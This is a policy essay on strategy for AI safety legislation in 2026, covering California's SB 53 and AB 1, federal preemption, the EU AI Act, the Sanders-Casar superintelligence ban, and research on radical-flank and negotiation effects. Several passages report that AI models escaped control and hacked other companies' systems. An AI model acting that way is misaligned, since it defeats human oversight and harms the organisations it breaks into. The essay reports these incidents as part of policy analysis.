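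The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, not companies, should set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom leaves office in January, but Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation.

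Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December. AB 1 would rewrite and rename SB 53 and place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also describes this arrangement. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) goes through AB 1 and a stricter bill, SB 27, clause by clause.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it adds to SB 53 |
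|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; an office that can write rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yearly independent audits |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 2026 | A framework for independent assessors; a register of auditors |
| California, AB 1 | Introduced | Evaluators inside companies; emergency shutdown; coverage from 10^25 training calculations instead of 10^26 |
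| California, SB 27 | Introduced | Limits on the share of computing power spent on AI research; a delay before companies can use new models for that research; possible limits on capabilities |
| California, SB 11 | Introduced | A moratorium |

This is close to what incrementalists predicted. Encode helped sponsor SB 53 and now sponsors AB 1 and SB 27. The legislators who wrote AB 1 were able to amend a law that already had definitions, deadlines and a reporting office. Mowshowitz judges that a year earlier SB 27 would have been well outside the Overton window, the range of policies politicians think they can safely support. He also reports that Nate Soares of MIRI found the bills heartening.

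But SB 53 was in force throughout the first half of 2026 without Newsom proposing anything like this. He acted after models had broken into other companies' systems, and he might have done so even if California had no AI law. SB 53 probably made his response faster and more detailed. The Illinois law is better evidence that a partial law can lead to a stricter one without a crisis, because the state's legislature voted before the July hack.

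AB 1 and SB 27 must also pass the same legislature that removed audits from SB 53. They start with more support, since the state's Department of Justice co-sponsors both and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author of AB 1. Supporters of a full demand can reply that the strictest of the main proposals still lets companies keep building more capable models, only more slowly.

### How federal law can override state law

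California can keep tightening its rules only while federal law leaves it free to do so. Preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides the rules of lower ones, works in several steps in the United States:

1. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law that conflicts with it.
2. Congress passes a statute and can specify which state laws it overrides. If it doesn't, courts may still find a conflict, for example because a company cannot obey both laws or because Congress meant to regulate the whole field alone.
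3. A company or the federal government asks a court to apply the statute to a particular state rule.
4. If the court agrees, the state can no longer enforce that rule, even though its legislature never repealed it.

Congress could impose a moratorium on state AI laws without replacing them, which would leave companies with no frontier AI rules.

A president alone cannot override state laws. An executive order can attach conditions to federal money or direct government lawyers to sue states, but a judge still needs a statute or the Constitution to strike a state law down. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. EPIC's claim about agencies is too strong as a general rule, because an agency's regulations can override state law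 if Congress has authorized them to. But Congress has passed very little on AI that could give agencies that authority. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Both votes came before SB 53 passed, so opponents of state regulation were not responding to its passage when they proposed the moratorium.

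SB 53 did give opponents of state AI laws a target. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the law drew criticism in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it. By November, Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones.

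In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered regulation in exchange for preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. States would lose the power to regulate AI development in particular for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

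As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state frontier laws. The executive order still exposes them to lawsuits, and KPMG thought it was unclear whether clauses letting companies follow federal rules instead would reduce that risk. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard. Such a standard would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, so it could still come through a bargain that gives Democrats national rules and Republicans preemption.

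### Whether SB 53 should become the national standard

ARI argues that SB 53 is a good first step for a state but would be a bad federal law, for four reasons. It has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. It sets no minimum for those promises, so a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it thinks the risk is unimportant. It gives the government no emergency powers. And Congress would have a hard time updating it.

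ARI's last reason explains how the same text could be a floor in California law and a ceiling in federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can return to a subject quickly. Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree it needs changing. The events of 2026 support ARI's reasoning. California enacted two related laws within a year of SB 53 and then began to rewrite SB 53, while Congress passed no frontier AI law.

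People who want one national rule also have good arguments. A developer sells the same model in every state, so if companies follow the strictest state law, voters elsewhere live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. Complying with different deadlines and definitions costs money without making anyone safer. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and another state could add its own. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, which know more than a state office about whether a model could help someone build a bomb.

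The complaint about cost is weaker than it was in 2025, because the three states' laws now share most of their text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that companies write and publish. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This agreement would make SB 53 easy to adopt nationally, which is what ARI fears. The complaint about voters is harder to answer, but it is a better argument for a national law than for a weak one.

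Whether an advocate should accept preemption depends on what the states would otherwise do. Suppose state laws stand at 0.15 on the strictness scale, and a federal bill would set 0.25 but freeze state law for three years. Without the bill, a large state would raise its law to 0.4 in that time with probability p. If equal increases in strictness add equal amounts of safety and developers follow the strictest state, waiting has an expected value of 0.15 + 0.25p, which is more than the bill's 0.25 if p is above 0.4. A federal copy of SB 53 at 0.15 would add nothing, so accepting a freeze in exchange for it would be a mistake whenever p is above zero.

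In June 2026, a cautious advocate might have put p below 0.4. By December, California's governor, his successor and the state's attorney general all wanted stricter rules. If the June draft had become law immediately, it would probably have stopped California from enforcing AB 1 until 2029.

A campaigner who wants an international halt has less to lose directly from a freeze on state laws, since no state can sign a treaty and the federal government would have to act in any case. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, points out that California's experience can give federal policymakers evidence from a law in operation. A freeze would end most of these state experiments. The report also says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

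### The EU AI Act after enactment

The European Union started with a broader and stricter law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and uses of AI it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants. Member states may not add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act is therefore a ceiling for France or Germany, much as the June draft would have been for California.

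The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 gives California no comparable powers.

By contrast, the EU delayed the rules for high-risk uses and simplified other obligations. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and European governments worried about falling behind the United States and China.

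The EU wrote the enforcement powers into the original Act, so they don't count as a later strengthening to set against the delays. Their arrival shows that a scheduled provision can survive two years of lobbying, but not that the Act created demand for anything stricter. The main changes to the text since enactment have loosened it, so the EU is a case of partial weakening. This weakening matters less to people worried about superintelligence, because the provisions that bear most directly on frontier developers took effect on time.

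California passed a weak law, SB 53, and is now trying to strengthen it, while the EU passed a stronger one and has had to defend it. One reason for the difference may be that the EU's high-risk rules reach thousands of ordinary businesses, which all had a reason to ask for delay. SB 53 binds a handful of companies, and making it stricter would raise costs for few other businesses.

### Drafting choices that keep later tightening possible

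A non-preemption clause in a federal law preserves states' power to set stricter rules. The Clean Air Act has one for most pollution from factories and power stations, which makes the federal limits a minimum. No provision in a state law such as SB 53 can stop Congress from overriding it, so advocates of state laws need allies in Washington who will insist on the clause.

Federal clauses that protect only existing state laws can stop states from strengthening those laws later. The NO FAKES Act, a bill on AI replicas of people's voices and faces, would override state laws on the subject but spare legal claims that already existed on 2 January 2025, according to Steptoe. A frontier AI bill with a similar clause and a cut-off date in mid-2026 would keep California's SB 53 but block AB 1, making SB 53 a ceiling for the state.

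Under scheduled tightening, the first law includes the stricter duty but gives it a later start date. The July 2025 version of SB 53 did this by requiring audits from 2030. Legislators may find a distant duty easier to accept, and opponents then need a new vote to stop it, though the EU's postponement shows that they may get one. A delay is easier to defend than a repeal, particularly when the standards or inspectors that the duty depends on aren't ready. Advocates who want the date to hold should therefore make sure the law also funds the preparations.

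A review date obliges someone to reconsider the law. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature on the law's scope from 2027. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also contains a finding that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller developers' models become dangerous. Neither provision changes any company's duties, but both give a later sponsor an official document to quote and make it harder for opponents to present the first law as a final settlement. AB 1 arrived before the first review was due.

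Rule-making powers let an agency tighten the law without a new statute. Critics of SB 1047 complained that a fixed threshold of computing power would become obsolete as training methods improved, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The July 2025 version of SB 53 addressed this by letting the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the legislature removed that power. California now needs a new bill to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 calculations. The EU's threshold for models that may pose systemic risks is already 10^25, and the Commission can change it itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

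The next government can use the same power to loosen a law it dislikes. A legislature can guard against this by setting a minimum in the statute and letting the agency only tighten the rules from there. An advocate choosing what to save in a negotiation may gain more from such a power than from a stricter rule today, if the agency is likely to use it. SB 27 would rely heavily on such a power, since the government would decide how the bill's limits on AI development change over time.

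## What a strict demand does to the chances of milder ones

California's legislature is considering both AB 1 and a moratorium, SB 11, this session. SB 11 may make AB 1 look reasonable by comparison, or it may convince moderate legislators that AI safety is a cause for extremists. Campaigners confidently predict one or the other, and they often conflate three effects that work differently.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards the first number or request they meet. In a demonstration published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A demand for a halt might similarly make yearly audits seem like a small request.

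The radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. For example, people might warm to Encode because they have heard from PauseAI, or they might dislike both because they cannot tell them apart.

A strict demand might also move the Overton window, the range of policies politicians can safely support. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the policy. For example, a senator who has privately favoured a ban for years may say so once a colleague has publicly backed one and kept her seat.

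Anchoring helps only a campaigner who is willing to settle. If a demand at 1 on the strictness scale moves legislators from 0.3 to 0.5, a campaigner who refuses everything below 1 still gets nothing. So anchoring can't be the reason for a full demand, and MIRI, which rejects haggling, does not offer it as one. A different group might benefit by asking for the 0.5, but only if one group's demand changes how legislators respond to another's.

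### Large requests followed by small ones

Robert Cialdini and colleagues published the best-known experiments on this in 1975. Researchers stopped people on a university campus and asked them to chaperone a group of juvenile delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some had first turned down a much larger request, to work as an unpaid counsellor for two hours a week for at least two years.

| Experiment | What people heard | Share who agreed to the zoo trip |
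|---|---|---|
| First | Only the small request | 17% |
| First | Both tasks described, with a choice of either | 25% |
| First | The large request, then the small one after they refused | 50% |
| Second | Only the small request | 32% |
| Second | The large request, then the small one from the same person | 56% |
| Second | The large request, then the small one from a different person | 11% |

Merely hearing about the larger task made little difference, which counts against the idea that people agreed simply because the second request seemed small by contrast. Cialdini's explanation was reciprocity, meaning that people felt some duty to give way because the person asking had done so. The second experiment fits this, because the advantage vanished when somebody else made the small request. Agreement fell below the level for people who heard the small request alone, though the groups were so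 small that the difference could be chance. A direct replication in Germany, published by Oliver Genschow and colleagues in 2021, also found that people were more likely to accept the small request after refusing the large one.

If legislators behave like these passers-by, MIRI's demand for a halt does little to help a group such as ARI when it asks for audits, because ARI has not given anything up and so nobody owes it a concession. The technique suits a single campaigner who asks for a halt and then visibly retreats to audits. That campaigner should probably retreat quickly, because a 1984 review by James Dillard and colleagues of such experiments found that the effect depends on making the second request soon after the first.

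Other research favours starting with a small request. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that 17 per cent of householders in one Californian town would let strangers put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76 per cent accepted the large one. An incrementalist could cite this result as readily as a hard bargainer could cite Cialdini's. But both experiments concern small favours between strangers, and a legislator also has lobbyists making large requests in the other direction, so neither is much evidence of which order works for laws.

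### Radical groups and support for moderate ones

The closest test of the radical flank effect is a pair of online experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, with 2,772 participants in total. One concerned the animal rights movement and the other the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's goals and tactics.

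Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, but a radical agenda did not have this effect. This seems to be because the radical tactics made the moderates look less radical by contrast, and participants identified with them more.

James Ozden and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing its overhead gantries over several days. The researchers had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had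 no comparison group of people who missed the protests, so other news from those weeks might explain part of this small rise.

Radicals may lose support for their own movement even if they help milder groups. A commenter on *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in defence of PauseAI, quotes an earlier experiment in which average support for a movement was 3.07 when its protest was moderate, 2.60 when it was extreme and 2.62 when it was highly extreme. Identification with the movement fell too, from 2.70 to 2.48 and 2.28. The essay's author replies that someone can dislike a movement and still back its cause, and that disruptive protest aims to recruit a committed few rather than please onlookers. But the author accepts that one part of the same research found some loss of support for the cause.

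These results are a poor guide to the effects of a strict demand made politely. MIRI asks for a halt through books and op-eds, and PauseAI keeps its protests legal. The nearest match in Simpson and colleagues' experiments is a group with a radical agenda and ordinary tactics, which did not change support for the moderates. That finding weakens the common claim that calls for a halt make audits look sensible, but it also doesn't support the fear that such calls hurt moderate groups.

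The experiments don't show how a strict demand affects the Overton window. Participants judged advocacy groups after reading a few paragraphs, while legislators decide whether a position is safe by watching what happens to colleagues who take it. A real bill with sponsors is better evidence of that effect.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, list its main provisions:

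- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. The term covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
- Advanced AI development stops until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models.
- A new cabinet-level agency monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence.
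- Individuals who break the rules face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.
- The United States seeks international agreements, and uses tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The bill therefore combines a permanent ban with a pause that can be lifted. A developer could resume work on systems below the banned level once the regulator had approved its plans. MIRI wants frontier development to stop everywhere, so even this bill asks for less than MIRI does, though the bill's sponsors may consider it enough.

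According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban not only superintelligence but also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Any one of these traits would make a system illegal, and possessing or funding such a system would be banned too. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that the first trait on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models can automate research and hack into computers. Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' existing AI.

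Schlangen opposes the bill, but the reading is plausible. A legislator who might accept a ban on a future machine could balk at banning today's products, and may then look more closely at any other bill with "AI safety" in its title.

Support came mainly from the left. *Congress*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asks members of Congress to sponsor the bill. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that Sanders and Casar also wanted potential Democratic presidential candidates to prioritize the ban. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. That is an attempt to move the Overton window, since a candidate can change what other politicians think is safe to say long before Congress votes.

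Some people who fear advanced AI declined to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Presidents Trump and Xi, so he was hardly objecting to strictness itself. Gary Marcus opposed the bill in a post the day it was announced, before its text was public. Marcus also favours regulation, and had wanted California's SB 1047 to pass even after its sponsor weakened it.

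In November Casar called for a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X on about the 6th. In an interview released on the 11th, he said a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might even win Republican votes. According to Reason, when asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill.

This resembles Cialdini's sequence in that the same person made a large request and then a smaller one. But Casar has not withdrawn the larger bill, so Republicans have no concession to reciprocate, and two months is a long gap for an effect that fades quickly. His new priority fits the definition of an incremental strategy better than it fits haggling, though it is still much stricter than any AI law in force in the United States.

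### Milder federal bills before and after

Congress already had milder bills when the ban arrived. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and replace state rules with uniform national standards. The same day, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

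More proposals followed in September. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other representatives, again one from each party, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents. Eleven days later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

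On 16 September a coalition including the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute sent Senate leaders its minimum terms. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. So the Alliance had already backed some specific terms a week before Steinhauser spoke of its "measured approach".

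After Sanders and Casar introduced their proposal, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was preparing a broad regulatory bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI. On 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs, announced a bipartisan outline of "sweeping" safety legislation.

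The number of milder proposals therefore grew, and several were stricter than anything Congress had seriously considered a year earlier. It is harder to tell whether any gained votes, since legislators risk much less by sponsoring a bill or releasing an outline than by voting for a bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Congress had still passed no frontier AI law by early December.

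Even a clear rise in support would not show that the ban bill caused it. The kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act came before the ban bill, and the Stop Rogue AI Act came out on the same day, so they can't have been responses to it. The senators had probably been negotiating their draft for some time before Stan reported on it.

The larger difficulty is that the same events drove both the strict bill and the milder ones. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, justifies the ban by pointing to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped control and hacked other companies. The coalition's letter cites the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers. If an alarming hack makes some legislators want a ban and others want audits, both kinds of bill will gain support at the same time even if neither affects the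 other. The November proposals also followed an election in which Democrats won both houses. Casar's post came a day after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Timing could also mislead in the other direction. The ban might have cost the FRONTIER Act some Republican support while the hacks won it more, and an observer would see only the net gain. Better evidence would come from legislators saying they backed a milder bill to head off the ban, or dropped one because it was associated with the ban. Steinhauser's statement is the closest evidence so far, and it points weakly towards the first effect, since the Alliance used the ban to describe its own position as measured and went on supporting binding rules.

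### The case that moratoriums leave worse politics behind

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that people who care only about preventing catastrophe should still oppose a pause. He was responding to a March 2026 bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres. Its sponsors wanted time to create strong federal safeguards, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

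The argument starts from the view that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on huge data centres that governments can find. Several private companies lead the field, so none has a monopoly, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke this arrangement, development might resume somewhere worse.

Leicht then predicts that a pause will fail in Congress. Its support comes from the populist left, including Sanders, and the populist right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley. Earlier causes that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as capping credit card interest, did not become law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and moderates distrust ideas that both fringes support.

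The failed attempt could also push moderate legislators away from safety proposals they might otherwise have supported. Moderates want to show donors and voters that they favour growth, and condemning the pause is an easy way to do it. Democratic moderates attacked the data centre bill within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First".

Winning a pause in the United States might be worse still, because a pause helps only if other countries join it, and a treaty takes far longer than a domestic law. Safety advocates would be one of the weaker groups in the coalition, with less influence than people worried about jobs, electricity bills or the power of technology companies. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic law and put off the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, where American voters couldn't control how they were used.

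Finally, Leicht argues that the radical flank effect cannot make the strategy work. The effect requires moderates who share the radicals' goal but propose milder means, and in March no moderate was proposing a milder version of the pause. A climate campaigner can welcome almost any measure that cuts emissions, but a diluted pause may do harm. Moderates who borrow from the movement are also likely to adopt the popular complaint about jobs and drop the concern about extinction. Leicht would instead start with transparency and whistleblower protection, build up independent auditing, and use what the auditors find to choose narrow interventions.

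There are now moderates who could benefit from a strict demand, though it was reasonable to claim in March that there were none. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September described advanced AI as a "plausibly existential" risk and asked for binding rules, a milder version of what Sanders and Casar want. Extinction has also remained part of the argument as the idea has spread. Khanna cited the risk of it, and Casar kept the ban on self-improving AI, the part of his bill closest to what safety advocates fear most. But Khanna and Casar are both progressives, so they don't show what a moderate senator would adopt.

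Leicht's point about the missing treaty is stronger. The September bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would begin without one. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had objected to this, and answered that no other industry gets to regulate itself through voluntary promises. That is a fair reply to the companies, but it does not explain what would stop development from moving to another country.

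The prediction of lasting damage is the hardest part to check. Moderates condemned the March bill, but six months later Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models. Either the damage was small or the summer's hacks outweighed it.

The harm done by lowering a milder law's chances depends on how much a campaigner values that law. Suppose a law at 0.3 on the strictness scale has an even chance of passing, and a campaign for a halt has a 2 per cent chance of success. If equal steps in strictness add equal safety, the campaign for a halt is worth 0.02. Lowering the milder law's chance by about 7 percentage points would cancel that gain, since 0.07 × 0.3 is roughly 0.02. A campaigner who thinks a law at 0.3 has only a 5 per cent chance of being strict enough could accept a fall of 40 points, since 0.4 × 0.05 is also 0.02. Two people could therefore agree with all of Leicht's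 predictions about Congress and still disagree about whether to ask for a halt.

### The case for outside pressure

In a 2023 case for public advocacy, Holly Elmore answered several of these points in advance. Elmore divides campaigning into an inside game, such as advising officials or working at an AI company, and an outside game of protests, petitions and public argument. People working on AI safety had put nearly all their effort into the inside game. Elmore thinks the two work best together, and that the outside game was cheap, neglected and open to people with no technical skills.

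The main example comes from animal welfare. The Humane League, a charity, asks food companies to adopt better standards and also protests against them. More radical activists break into farms at night, take animals and film what they find. Companies agree to the charity's terms because the alternative is worse for them. An AI company that feared public anger might likewise welcome outside testers it would otherwise turn away.

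Elmore also thinks a demand to pause changes the starting point of the debate. People who treat the status quo as normal see every restriction as a loss that its supporters have to justify, but if the debate starts from not building the technology, developers have to prove it safe. "Pause AI" is also short enough to keep its meaning when people repeat it, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Elmore leaves the details to elected legislatures and wants advocates to show popular support for the goal.

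Advocates of a pause could point to some public support. YouGov polled American adults in the week after the 2023 pause letter and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour of a pause, depending on the wording. Another organisation repeated the poll and got 51 per cent. *Explaining the Joke* adds that five to ten personal letters may be enough to change a politician's position on a new issue, an estimate based on a few interviews. It would apply less now that AI companies spend heavily on elections.

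Elmore's history is weaker support than it looks. It includes the successful campaigns against slavery and drunk driving and for women's right to vote, but leaves out movements that pushed just as hard and failed. It also includes the campaign for Prohibition, in which outside pressure won a nationwide American ban on alcohol, but the ban lasted only from 1920 to 1933 because public support did not last long enough to keep it.

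Elmore concedes that AI could become a partisan issue. If an unpopular politician took up the slogan, everyone on the other side might turn against regulation. Elmore's proposed remedy is a broad coalition that nobody can assign to one party. Leicht sees this coalition as a liability. They disagree partly about what a senator would conclude from seeing Sanders and Bannon on the same platform. Elmore would expect the senator to notice how many voters the two reach together, while Leicht expects the senator to notice that both are on the fringe. The answer probably depends on how many of the senator's own voters already agree with the coalition.

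Elmore expects a strict demand to make other measures look moderate by comparison, but the experiments by Simpson and colleagues don't support this for an agenda alone. The animal welfare example works through a threat, which doesn't need that contrast, as the agenda-setter model shows. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 1 (a halt), there is no law yet, and the pivotal legislator's ideal law is at 0.2. She will reject a bill at 0.45, because it is 0.25 too strict for her and having no law is only 0.2 too lax. Now suppose she thinks that if she rejects it, there is a 10 per cent chance that public anger will force through a halt. A halt would be 0.8 too strict, so rejecting the bill now gives her an expected distance from her ideal of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The bill is only 0.25 away, so she votes for it.

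This works even if the people demanding the halt would never settle, because somebody else drafts the bill at 0.45. It also works if they are polite. But she must believe that the halt has more than about an 8 per cent chance of passing in this example. If everyone regards the demand as hopeless, she has no reason to move, however often she hears it. Outside pressure matters because it can raise her estimate, and polls, letters and election results are more likely to do that than the wording of the demand.

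A narrower ban is a more credible threat than a halt, but legislators fear it less. If Casar's ban on self-improving AI stood at 0.6, she would find the bill at 0.45 attractive only if she thought the ban had more than a 25 per cent chance of passing. For a campaigner who mainly wants the milder bill, the narrower ban is therefore the more useful threat only if legislators think it is at least three times as likely to pass as a halt.

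## Whether asking for a halt costs access and credibility

Many incrementalists believe that officials drafting a rule soon stop consulting a group that calls for a halt, because they decide that the group is unserious or that nothing they can offer would satisfy it. The group then has no say over the rules that do pass. On this view, a campaigner who calls for a halt that will never happen loses the credibility needed later to argue for a measure that might pass, such as an audit clause.

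Access to officials can be worth having. Anthropic got most of what it asked for in SB 1047, and the New York legislators who kept talking to their governor won a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Suppose a group that officials consult can raise the next law from 0.15 to 0.2 on the strictness scale, and calling for a halt cuts its chance of being consulted from 80 to 40 per cent. The call then lowers the law's expected strictness by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If equal steps up the scale add equal safety, the call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a halt by at least about two and a half percentage points. The loss is smaller if officials consult another group that argues for the same clause, and larger if they cannot tell the groups apart and stop consulting any of them.

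Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and hoard "status and credibility points". MIRI declined, accepting that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term", because it expected to keep a reputation for honesty. It also reasoned that many organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, so one more would add little, while few were stating the whole case in public. This second argument holds only as long as the others stay pragmatic, because if every organisation did the same as MIRI, the movement would have no one with access to policymakers.

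### What moderates learn from the people they talk to

A campaigner who loses access may also lose good critics. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris argues that this loss matters a great deal. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that designs safety measures AI companies could adopt cheaply. He calls people who do such work "moderates" and people who demand costly restrictions, such as those at MIRI and PauseAI, "radicals."

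Moderates spend much of their time trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI. These staff notice if Shlegeris bluffs or his argument has a weak step, and they often teach him something, so he expects these conversations to change his mind. He doesn't need to sound more confident than he is, make his writing go viral, or ally himself with activists who agree with him for unrelated reasons. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win first. People who work on radical policy change often strike Shlegeris as sloppy in their thinking and out of touch with reality.

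He does not consider the claim a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy, and he thinks working inside an AI company carries serious risks of its own. He also admits that he mostly treats being a moderate and talking to company staff as the same thing.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing moderate-sounding things. His examples were a forecast whose middle estimate put human-level AI around 2050 and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. Other commenters corrected him on the date of the forecast and on what Carlsmith had assumed, and he accepted the corrections. One added that the forecast had very wide margins and gave about a 25 per cent chance of such AI by 2040. Another pointed out that someone can hold extreme beliefs and still work by moderate means. Shlegeris is an example, since he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly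 lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

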